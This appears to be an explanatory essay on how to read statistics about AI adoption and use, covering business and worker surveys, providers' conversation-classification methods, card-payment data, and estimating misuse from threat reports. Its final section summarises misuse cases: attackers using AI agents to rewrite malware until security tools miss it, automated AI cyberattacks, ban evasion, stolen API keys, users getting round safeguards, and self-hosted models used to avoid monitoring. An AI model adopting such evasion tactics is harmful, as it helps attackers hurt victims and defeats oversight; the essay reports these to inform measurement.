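The Bureau changed its wording a second time less than a year later. Because of an executive order, it has asked businesses since 19 October 2026 whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reproduces the new question, which also has different examples, such as "SI-powered forecasting or pricing". Some respondents may think the new name means something more advanced than the chatbot they use, while others may recognise their own use in the new examples.

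So far the effect of the new wording looks small. The last survey with the old wording gave 24.6 per cent, and the next two gave 24.2 and 25.0. The rate had been rising by about 0.3 points per survey, so the new figures are slightly below the earlier trend. But the rate has moved more than that with no change of wording, falling from 18.9 to 17.5 per cent between late January and early February 2026. Each survey goes to a different sixth of the sample, so single movements are unreliable, and analysts usually average four or six surveys before they look for a trend.

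### What period to ask about

A survey question that covers a longer period counts more occasional users. The polling company Gallup asked 23,717 American workers in early 2026 how often they used AI in their job. Thirteen per cent used it daily, 28 per cent at least a few times a week, and 50 per cent at least a few times a year, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). Any of these figures could accurately be described as the share of workers who use AI.

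The Real-Time Population Survey shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In November 2025, 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI for their job, but 35 per cent had used it in the previous week and 12 per cent had used it every day. Weekly use had reached nearly 40 per cent by the second quarter of 2026, according to the writer Dror Poleg, who tracks the series.

Survey results can be closer when the questions specify a period of use. Fortune (2026) reported that Gallup's figure for daily use in autumn 2025 was also 12 per cent, even though Gallup asked about all AI and the other survey asked only about generative AI. A single match could be luck, but people probably have a clearer idea of what they do every day than of whether they count as AI users at work.

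### How to weight the answers

The table below uses a U.S. example to show how much weighting matters. The shares of firms and employment come from Allen, and the adoption rates for the two largest groups come from the U.S. Census Bureau for spring 2026. The other two rates are illustrative.

| Staff | Share of firms (per cent) | Share of employment (per cent) | Adoption (per cent) | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
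| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–49 | 95 | 26.6 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 4.7 |
| 50–99 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 27 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 32 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 250 or more | 0.9 | 56.2 | 37 | 0.3 | 20.8 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | | 18 | 31 |

The points in the last two columns are each group's adoption rate multiplied by its share of firms or of employment. The largest firms add only 0.3 points to the firm-weighted rate, because fewer than one firm in a hundred is that big, but they add 20.8 points to the employment-weighted rate, about two-thirds of the total.

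The Census Bureau's own data give almost the same result. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the bureau added a long supplement of AI questions to its usual survey. Using those data, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. Both rates have since risen, to about 23 and 34 per cent when the same method is applied to Willison's averages for each size group up to early October 2026.

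### What is left of the executives' 78 per cent

Weighting by employment raises the official American figure from 18 per cent to about 32 per cent, still 46 points below the 78 per cent from the executive survey. No plausible error in the example could close that gap, because even if every firm with 250 or more staff used AI and the other rates stayed the same, the employment-weighted rate would be only 66 per cent.

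The executive survey's data also suggest that weighting isn't the main cause. Allen identifies its 78 per cent figure as employment-weighted, although Yotzov and colleagues, and ONS after them, present it as the share of American firms that use AI. When every firm counts equally, the rate falls to 69.4 per cent. Large firms make up a far greater share of the panel than of the economy. But if the panel's firms had used AI at the rates the table gives for firms of their size, the overall rate would have been only about 27 per cent.

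Part of the remaining difference must come from showing executives a list of technologies. The list includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data, which some firms had for years before anyone asked them about "AI". Firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, accounted for only 54 per cent of employment, but that is still well above the Census Bureau's 32 per cent for AI of every kind.

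Executives may also count their own use of AI as the firm's. Across the four countries that Yotzov and colleagues studied, 72 per cent of respondents used AI themselves in a typical working week and 69 per cent of firms used it, though the figures don't show whether the respondents who used AI worked at the firms that did. An executive who asks a chatbot to polish a speech could reasonably tick "text generation", while an office manager at the same firm could reasonably answer on the Census form that the business doesn't use AI.

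The workers' answers provide a rough check on both. Anyone who uses AI for their job works at a firm where somebody uses it, so the employment-weighted rate for firms should be at least as high as the rate for workers. But in late 2025, 35 per cent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, while firms that said they had used any AI in the previous two weeks accounted for only 32 per cent of employment. The surveys cover slightly different people, since the Census Bureau leaves out public administration and the worker survey doesn't. Even so, the Census figure is probably too low as a measure of how many people work where AI is used. Allen treats the executives' 78 per cent as a good upper bound on access to AI at work, and the true figure probably lies between the two.

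### The same comparison in Britain

British surveys show a similar spread. In June 2026, 35 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology, according to ONS. In another ONS survey that spring and early summer, 55 per cent of employees said they used AI for work or education. The Bank of England's panel of executives, which also covers firms with at least ten staff, gave 71 per cent around the turn of the year. (The government's AI Adoption Research, which asked a narrower question by telephone in 2025, gave 16 per cent.)

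This comparison rules out several of the explanations that are possible in the American case. ONS and the Bank of England show firms nearly identical lists of technologies, and both figures leave out the smallest firms. Timing can't explain the difference either, because adoption was rising and the executives gave the higher figure several months earlier.

Weighting by size can explain only part of the gap. The ONS rate among businesses with 250 or more staff was 49 per cent, so giving large firms more weight couldn't raise the overall rate much above that, which leaves at least 20 points unexplained. ONS excludes finance, where the Bank's panel finds some of the highest adoption, but finance employs too few people to explain the rest. The most likely causes are differences in who answers the survey and in which firms agree to join a panel of executives. If so, the lists of technologies that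 the St. Louis Fed emphasises can't fully explain the American gap either.

The figure for employees also needs care, because it includes the self-employed, people in the public sector and anyone who used AI only for a course of study. ONS also quotes a survey that asked British workers about using AI in their jobs, which gave around 36 per cent. The two surveys of workers differ by 19 points, which is almost as large as the difference between employees and businesses that ONS sets out to explain.

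### Use that the employer doesn't know about

One explanation for the gap between worker and firm surveys is shadow AI, the use of AI at work without managers' knowledge or approval. Surveys from 2023 and 2024 found a fair amount of it. Allen doubts that it still explains much of the gap, because so many executives now say their firms use AI.

The Census supplement provides a better measure because it had separate questions about the business and its workers. Eighteen per cent of firms used AI in a business function, and 23 per cent had workers who used it for their tasks. So in at least 5 per cent of firms, workers used AI although the business reported that it did not. Weighted by employment, the figures were 32 and 41 per cent, and the minimum was 9 per cent. The true shares must be higher than these minimums, because Bonney and colleagues also found some firms that had adopted AI but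 whose workers didn't use it for their tasks.

Most of this use probably isn't secret, since the person filling in the form knew about it. For example, an accountant may use a free chatbot with the owner's permission at a firm that has never bought or planned any AI. The count still misses use that the respondent doesn't know about. Surveys of workers capture this hidden use, but can't distinguish it from approved use unless they include a question about whether the employer allows it, and workers who are breaking a rule have a reason to deny it or skip the question.

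### "Do not know" and the pressure to say yes

In the Census survey, 10 to 11 per cent of respondents say they do not know whether their business uses AI. The Bureau keeps them in the denominator, so they lower the published rate as much as firms that said no. If 18 per cent say yes and 10.5 per cent don't know, the rate among firms that gave a definite answer is about 20 per cent. If every unsure firm used AI, the rate would be 28.5 per cent. Both adjusted rates are still well below the executives' figure.

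Survey respondents at large firms are probably less likely to know how much AI their firm uses, because no one person sees all of it. When the ONS asked businesses how extensively they used AI and how many of their staff used it, larger ones were much more likely to be unsure. This matters most for employment-weighted rates, because more than half of American employment is in the largest firms.

Executives may know more, but they may also feel the pressure to claim AI use that Allen describes. No one has measured this directly. In the Bank of England's panel, the adoption rate rose from 61 to 71 per cent in less than a year, which could reflect real growth, growing pressure, or both. One sign that the pressure isn't overwhelming is that about nine in ten of the executives in the four countries said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the past three years. Executives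 who wanted to impress the central bank would surely have claimed some benefit.

### Why adoption says little about intensity

A firm counts as an adopter whether one employee uses AI occasionally or the whole firm depends on it. Among British businesses with ten or more staff that use AI, only 10 per cent say they use it extensively, which is about 3.5 per cent of all businesses of that size. Since late 2023 the adoption rate has nearly tripled, from around 12 to around 35 per cent, while the average number of AI technologies per adopter has risen only from 1.4 to 1.6. The number of technologies is a crude measure of how much a firm uses AI, as ONS acknowledges, because a firm can use a single one for almost everything it does.

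American firms look similar. Of the adopters in the Census supplement, 57 per cent used AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions it covered. Executives in the four-country study personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a separate survey of American executives, describes adoption as "widespread but shallow".

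The businesses most likely to use AI can be the least likely to use it extensively when they do use it, so adoption rates can mislead about which firms depend on it most. In Britain, the largest businesses are the most likely to use AI, at 49 per cent, compared with 28 per cent of those with fewer than ten staff. But among businesses that use it, 17 per cent of the smallest report extensive use, compared with 9 per cent of the largest. A large company has more departments, so it is more likely that at least one has tried AI, while a designer who works with one assistant may use it for half of their work. ONS warns that the questions are new and the results early.

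### What random samples and fixed questions add

All of these figures are self-reported. The best surveys use probability samples. The Census Bureau, for example, selects businesses at random from a register, and each business has a known probability of selection. This stops researchers from favouring firms that they have heard of or that want to talk about AI. It also lets statisticians work out how much the result would typically vary from one sample to another.

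"Nationally representative" is a looser description, which may mean only that the respondents match the national mix of ages, regions and so on, however the researchers found them. Some worker surveys do start from random selection. In July 2026, for example, Ipsos (2026) polled 1,747 adults about AI at work, using a panel that it describes as probability-based.

Even a random sample can give a biased estimate if the businesses that reply differ from those that don't. About 117,000 businesses answered the Census supplement, and Bonney and colleagues put the response rate at around 10 per cent. If, for example, 18 per cent of the businesses that replied used AI but only 14 per cent of the others did, the true rate would be 14.4 per cent. If 25 per cent of the others used it, the true rate would be 24.3 per cent. The published margin of error is small because so many businesses replied, but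 it covers only chance variation in which businesses were sampled, and the U.S. Census Bureau warns that it doesn't measure systematic bias.

The Bureau does correct for some differences between businesses that reply and those that don't. If few small restaurants in Ohio answer, for instance, the ones that do get more weight. The correction uses state, industry and three size classes, the largest being 20 or more employees. It treats a workshop with 25 staff and a company with 25,000 as the same size, although businesses of those sizes adopt AI at very different rates. It also can't correct for anything the Bureau doesn't know about a business, such as whether the owner likes new technology.

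Fixed questions make it possible to compare firms with one another and one month with the next. The Census survey used the same wording, design and two-week period throughout the rise from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent between November 2025 and early October 2026. That makes the rise better evidence of growth than any comparison between two different surveys, or than the Bureau's figures for any period in which the question changed.

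## Reading usage data from AI providers and payment records

Usage data record what people actually do with AI. An AI provider's logs hold the text of each conversation, along with the account, the time and the number of tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and providers often charge by the million.) A payment company's records show who bought an AI service and for how much. Unlike surveys, neither source depends on anyone's memory or honesty, but each company has data only on its own customers and chooses what to publish.

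### How chats become percentages

A provider can't publish its users' conversations, and it has far too many for staff to read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has Claude do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out the method, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights:

1. Software draws a random sample of conversations.
2. Claude answers a set question about each one, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
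3. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups called clusters.
4. The software discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Claude gives each remaining cluster a title and a short description, then checks them and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
6. Analysts see the titles, the descriptions and each cluster's share of the sample.

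*CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies whether attackers can extract private information from such a system, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum in step 4. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, that minimum would hide any use rarer than one conversation in 5,000 or merge it into a larger cluster. The method therefore works well for common uses but badly for rare ones, even serious ones, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge.

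In a test on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, Clio put 94 per cent in the right broad category. Guessing would have got 5 per cent right, which implies about 20 categories. Real chats are probably harder to sort, since people change the subject halfway through or never explain what they want.

Even an accuracy of 94 per cent is too low for measuring small categories. If the errors were spread evenly over the other 19 categories, a category that really accounts for 10 per cent of chats would appear as 9.7 per cent, a negligible difference. One that accounts for 0.1 per cent would appear as 0.4 per cent, four times its true share, because it would also include misclassified chats from all the larger categories.

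Badly worded questions can distort the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even those that contain no relevant evidence. If the question is about the user's attitude to running, Claude might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes it. If the question is what went wrong in each conversation, and "nothing" isn't a possible answer, the results will overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic removed one question from a University of Oxford study because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters. Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can compare the clusters with the conversations.

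### What people use Claude and ChatGPT for

Clio's first published results came from one million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10 per cent of them, and writing, research and education each made up between 6 and 10 per cent.

Anthropic now publishes this kind of analysis in a series called the Economic Index. Earlier editions used seven-day samples. The March 2026 edition covered a million conversations from a week in February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. For the newest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day from ordinary chats and Cowork, a version of Claude for longer tasks. It also added a classifier that sorts what each conversation produced into more than 30 types. In 93 per cent of these conversations, Claude produced something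 the classifier could name, most often an explanation (17 per cent), a document or report (15 per cent) or guidance (11 per cent). The 94 per cent accuracy from the Clio test may not apply to this newer classifier.

For ChatGPT, the main source is a September 2025 working paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. Many of them worked at OpenAI, which gave the team access to data that other economists can't get. The team sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. A language model filtered out private information, and five classifiers then labelled the messages, for instance by topic and by whether they concerned work. The paper includes the exact text of the classifiers and an appendix on how the team validated them, so other researchers can try the same labels on their own conversation data.

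Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. The share unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2025.

Clio's first results and the ChatGPT study both leave out business accounts, which makes the 73 per cent non-work share of ChatGPT use hard to interpret. When a firm buys its staff a business plan, their work conversations disappear from the sample and the non-work share rises, even if nobody has changed how they use ChatGPT. Programming is a fairly small share of ChatGPT use but one of the main uses of Claude, so neither company's figures describe AI use in general.

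Usage logs are best at showing when people use AI for different purposes. Anthropic found that on 14 April 2026, the day before the American tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. A survey question about the past two weeks would average out the weekend pattern, and few people could recall later how many tax questions they had asked in April.

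Logs are much worse at showing who is asking. In spring 2026 Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 people's answers to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but only 4 per cent of sessions were for management tasks, presumably because managers mostly use Claude for other things. An analyst who guessed people's occupations from their chats would have missed most of the managers.

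How often people use AI for a task also doesn't measure how important that use is. Anthropic released a study of 207,049 research sessions in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of Claude sessions. But the scientists surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

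### When a share falls and the volume rises

Providers mostly publish each task's share of usage, which can fall even while people do more of that task. In the invented example below, a provider's traffic triples in five months, and each coding conversation uses 15 times as many tokens as any other conversation. That ratio is realistic, because in the June Economic Index, work conversations in which an app was built used more than three times the median number of tokens, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median.

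| | January | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Coding conversations | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Coding share of conversations | 30 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Coding share of tokens | 87 per cent | 79 per cent |

The amount of coding has doubled, but its share of usage has fallen, so the shares alone would make coding look like it was in decline. In June, coding makes up a fifth of the provider's conversations but about four-fifths of its tokens. Conversations are better for measuring how often people turn to AI for something, and tokens are better for measuring how much computing power it takes.

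In OpenAI's data, the work share of ChatGPT use similarly fell from 47 to 27 per cent, but Chatterji and colleagues describe work use as still growing, though more slowly than non-work use.

A task can also move to a product that the data don't count. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March 2026 edition that the ten most common tasks had fallen from 24 to 19 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service. The share fell partly because coding was moving to the API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. Someone with only the chat figures might have concluded that customers were losing interest in coding.

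### Counting users

A "user" in a company's announcement may be an account or a device rather than a person, and an active user is one who used the service within a stated period. By mid-2025 ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, who sent over 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each on average. If a small group sends most of the messages, the typical user may send far fewer.

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land. These figures can't rank the two companies, because the companies may not have counted the same things. If they did, OpenAI would be ahead, since anyone who uses a service in a given week has also used it that month, and its monthly figure must therefore be at least 1.2 billion.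 The size of its lead would still be unknown, because an app with 1 billion monthly users could have 300 million weekly users or 900 million.

But the companies don't count the same things. OpenAI's figure covers all its users, while Alphabet's covers one app, excluding people who use Gemini only inside other Google products. The totals also depend on whether someone with a work account and a personal account counts twice, and whether opening the app without typing anything counts as use. Companies may differ on both, so ranking them would require a common definition of a user as well as a common period.

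### What a payment proves

Ramp (2026), the corporate card company, estimates business adoption for its AI Index by searching the card payments, invoices and bank transfers of more than 85,000 American business customers for AI products, using the seller's name and the individual lines on receipts. A business counts as an adopter in any month it pays for one. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports the latest figure, 56.8 per cent for October 2026. The Census Bureau's survey gave 25.0 per cent for the second half of that month.

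A payment is good evidence that a firm bought something, but it doesn't show that anyone used it. As Benaich points out, a company can pay for a subscription that its staff rarely use. A firm with no recorded AI payments may still use AI. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) warns that Ramp's figures, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis added to its public database in October, miss free tools and AI features built into other software. In December 2025, for example, only 4.3 per cent of Ramp's customers paid Google for AI. Ramp said this was probably an undercount, because many businesses get Gemini at no extra cost with Google's office software.

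Ramp's figure is more than twice as high as the Census survey's, even though the survey also counts free tools. If both sources covered the same firms and the answers were accurate, Ramp's figure should usually be lower.

The mix of firms in Ramp's sample can't explain the whole difference. Its small businesses had a 50.0 per cent adoption rate in September, higher than the 37 per cent that the Census Bureau found in spring among firms with at least 250 staff. Ramp's lowest published rate for any sector is 33.0 per cent, for hotels and restaurants. That is above the official average for all businesses, so reweighting the sectors to match the economy couldn't bring the total down to 25 per cent.

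Ramp also has customers backed by venture capital. *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (Ramp, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of them paid for AI in March 2026, compared with 50.4 per cent of all customers. The rate among the rest would have been 43 per cent if a fifth of all customers were venture-backed, and about 31 per cent if two-fifths were. The official figure at the time was 18.9 per cent, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026).

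That leaves two likely explanations. One is that Ramp's customers may be unusual even among firms of the same size, sector and funding, because a business that picks a modern spending platform is probably more willing to try other new software. Ramp (2025) called this "a fair criticism". The other is that the people who answer the Census survey may not know about AI that their firm pays for, as Yotzov and colleagues suspect. Both are probably true to some extent. Researchers could find out how much each contributes by matching individual firms' survey answers to their payments.

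Payment data are more useful for measuring intensity. Among Ramp's customers that pay for AI, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October, while the median among the top 1 per cent was about $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, a concentration that a yes-or-no adoption rate can't show.

Researchers can also use high-frequency data to test popular claims about AI. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) finds that businesses' token use is steady through the working week and falls sharply at the weekend, as their card spending does. Stevens argues that if software agents were increasingly working around the clock, use would be spread more evenly. This is good evidence that people still start most of the work. It is weaker evidence of how much the agents then do alone, because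 an agent that runs unsupervised for six hours after a programmer starts it on Monday morning would produce the same weekly pattern.

### How first figures change

Payment data appear within weeks, but the first version of a figure can be badly wrong. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (May 2026) reported that 34.4 per cent of Ramp's customers had paid Anthropic in April and 32.3 per cent OpenAI. Ramp then changed its method to capture more of what larger companies spend. Its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gave the first results under the new method, with Anthropic at 41 per cent in May, up 2.5 points from April, and OpenAI at 39.5 per cent, down 0.1. These results imply that OpenAI was still ahead in April, with about 39.6 per cent to Anthropic's 38.5.

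| | April, old method | April, implied by new method | May, new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34.4 per cent | 38.5 per cent | 41.0 per cent |
| OpenAI | 32.3 per cent | 39.6 per cent | 39.5 per cent |

The new method shows OpenAI still ahead in April and Anthropic overtaking it in May. The change in method is a series break, so comparing the old April figure with the new May one would make it look as if OpenAI gained seven points in a month when its adoption was flat.

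Late payments can have a similar effect. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that AI spending per employee in the top 1 per cent of firms fell by 9.7 per cent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp gave several reasons, including summer holidays and lower prices, but warned that more transactions could arrive. By late October its August figure had risen to $8,568. Unless the July figure has risen by a similar amount, spending rose in August.

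### Use that leaves no log

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it without the developer's involvement, so no AI provider logs the conversations. A firm that rents cloud processors to run one leaves a payment record, and Ramp counts such spending as AI, according to TechInformed. But the bill may not show which model the firm ran or what it used the model for. A firm that runs the model on its own machines leaves neither provider logs nor AI payment records.

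Ramp estimates the use of open-weight models from payments to routing platforms, which pass customers' requests on to many models. In August 2026, 3.6 per cent of its customers paid a routing platform. Ramp thinks the true share using open-weight models is probably lower, because these platforms also sell access to closed models. But the estimate misses firms that run open-weight models on their own machines, so the true share could be higher.

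Usage data from AI providers doesn't cover models that people run themselves. This gap may be small for estimates of ordinary business use, but it is more serious for estimates of misuse, because people who want to avoid a provider's monitoring have the most reason to run their own model.

### What outsiders can check

Providers have commercial reasons to keep usage data private, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, since competitors could learn about the providers' customers from it. Companies that do publish usually choose the questions themselves. In spring 2026, Anthropic instead let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and research groups at Stanford and Oxford design their own studies of Claude use. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations.

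Anthropic (2026) describes agreements that let the company review the researchers' work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential business information and details that would help people break its rules. The researchers could publish unflattering results. The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

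Anthropic still had a good deal of control over the studies. It picked three groups it already knew, drew the samples and left out business customers. In each study, it also edited or removed clusters that accounted for 3 to 4.3 per cent of conversations, and told the researchers why. These clusters mostly described how users had got round its safeguards.

The researchers saw only aggregate results, so they couldn't check whether Claude had labelled the conversations correctly. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude conversations.

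Privacy risks make it hard to give outsiders more data. Anthropic had a team at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the released data. The team failed to do so, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster, which will also hide more rare uses.

Some checks would require little loss of privacy. Providers could publish the total number of conversations alongside the shares, so readers could work out volumes. They could also ask a random sample of users for permission to show one conversation each to independent reviewers, who would label it without seeing the label Claude gave it. With 400 conversations, the reviewers could measure an accuracy of 94 per cent to within about two percentage points. They would need more conversations for rare categories,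 and users who refused permission might have chats that are harder to label.

Researchers can also bypass the provider and, as Sehgal and colleagues did, ask users for their chat histories. They can then see which conversations a classifier got wrong and follow one person across several companies' products. The sample will be small, though, and people with something to hide are less likely to take part.

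## Estimating misuse from providers' detection reports

Few criminals would share their chat histories with researchers, so most of the direct evidence on how they use AI comes from the companies whose products they misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft look for misuse and describe some of what they find in threat reports. The reports are good evidence that a particular kind of misuse exists. It is much harder to establish that misuse is common or growing, though people also cite the reports to show this.

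### What the companies publish

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, an investigation at the company can start with its detection tools, the team that enforces its rules, an intelligence partner or public information. Investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts. For the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), analysts drew on their own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations respond to break-ins, as well as on Gemini. Some of Google's cases can therefore start with a victim instead of a chatbot log.

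The companies mostly disclose case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, has eight: three on scams, four on covert influence campaigns and one on what OpenAI calls virtual targeting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions.

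In one of Anthropic's cases, a suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malicious software, and to rewrite the software if they had. Another case concerned suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. They broke into one software company and obtained data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

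In November, Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the tools were fast but left obvious traces. If automated attacks typically leave such traces, investigators will find a larger share of them than of careful attacks by people, and automation will look more common than it is.

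The companies don't publish the figures needed to estimate misuse from these cases, such as how many conversations they searched and how much misuse they missed. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. The number of cases also depends on which ones the companies choose to include. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) had ten cases and the February 2026 edition had eight, but this doesn't show that misuse fell.

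### Why a count of bans is not a rate of misuse

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixty-nine per cent had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5 per cent had used it to move through a victim's network after breaking in.

These shares cover only accounts for which the researchers had enough detail to classify the techniques, so the 832 are a subset of the accounts that Anthropic banned for this reason. Dividing 832 by the number of Claude users would not give a meaningful rate.

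A complete list of bans would still count accounts rather than offenders. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found requests for help with evading bans and a lively trade in chatbot accounts. One person could therefore account for a dozen bans. Offenders can also use someone else's account. One of the ShinyHunters attackers spent about three weeks using a stolen API key, the code that gives a customer's software access to a model. In the provider's records, that activity would appear to come from the customer.

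Adding the companies' figures together can also count the same person or operation twice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes an influence operator who used more than one company's model, so two providers could each ban the same person. Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a method that Anthropic later described in its Russian espionage case, so that operation could appear in both companies' figures.

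Some misuse is invisible to every provider, including misuse of open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Maras also mentions Xanthorox, a language model purportedly built for cybercrime that runs on its developer's own servers.

### Looking for 100 conversations in a million

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 90 per cent of the malicious conversations (its sensitivity). It does not flag 99.9 per cent of the harmless ones (its specificity), but wrongly flags the other 0.1 per cent.

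| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8 per cent of the flagged conversations are malicious. Harmless conversations are so common that even the detector's low error rate produces 11 false alarms for every real case. If the provider published all 1,090 flags as misuse, it would overstate the number of malicious conversations elevenfold.

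There is a standard correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top of the fraction removes the false alarms, and the bottom allows for the cases that the detector missed. The flagged rate here is 0.00109 (more exactly, 0.0010899), so the calculation is:

(0.0010899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0000899 / 0.899 = 0.0001

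This is 0.01 per cent, or 100 conversations in a million, which is correct. But the formula works only if the provider knows the specificity almost perfectly. The next table shows the estimates the provider would get from the same 1,090 flags if its figure for specificity were slightly wrong.

| Specificity the provider assumes | Estimated malicious conversations |
| --- | --- |
| 99.89 per cent | −11 |
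| 99.90 per cent (correct) | 100 |
| 99.91 per cent | 211 |
| 99.95 per cent | 656 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. A mistake about sensitivity matters far less here. If the provider thought the detector caught 80 per cent of malicious conversations instead of 90 per cent, its estimate would be 113.

To measure the specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point, the provider would need to run the detector on about 380,000 conversations known to be harmless. Even then, the estimate could be anywhere from about zero to 210. The test conversations would also have to resemble real ones, including those of novelists, security professionals and others whose harmless requests can look suspicious.

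Human review avoids much of this problem. If investigators read all 1,090 flagged conversations and correctly pick out the 90 malicious ones, they can divide 90 by the sensitivity and get 100 without knowing the specificity. The estimate still depends on the sensitivity. If the detector actually caught only 45 per cent of malicious conversations, the same 90 cases would imply a total of 200.

Sensitivity is hard to measure because the provider would have to find the misuse that its detector missed. In the example, ten of the 998,910 conversations that the detector didn't flag are malicious, so a reviewer who read a random 100,000 of them would find one on average. Staff can test the detector with staged attacks instead, but the result applies only to the kinds of attack they think of.

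### What a rising count can mean

Suppose the provider's investigators in this example have time to read only 200 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random, and always judge them correctly. They will confirm about 17 cases. The table shows how this number would change the following year under four circumstances, with the total number of conversations unchanged.

| What changed | Flagged | Read | Confirmed |
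| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1,090 | 200 | 17 |
| Misuse doubles | 1,180 | 200 | 31 |
| The detector makes half as many false alarms | 590 | 200 | 31 |
| The provider has twice as many investigators | 1,090 | 400 | 33 |
| A new rule makes another 100 conversations count as misuse | 1,180 | 200 | 31 |

The number of confirmed cases nearly doubles in every scenario, although criminals change their behaviour in only one. Outsiders who know only that number can't tell which scenario occurred. The number of flags would help a little, but a doubling of misuse and the new rule produce the same number of flags.

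The same difficulty affects the main trend that Guru and colleagues report. They gave each banned account a risk score out of 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They take this as a sign that attackers are using AI in more dangerous ways, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

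Some evidence supports their interpretation. Signs of activity inside victims' networks became more common, while requests for help developing attack tools fell by 12 per cent. But the median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques hardly changed.

The risk categories may make a modest change look large. Most accounts were low risk in the first half and medium risk in the second, so the boundary between them must be near the middle of the scores, where a small increase can move many accounts across it. For example, if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, an average increase of about six points would produce the whole rise.

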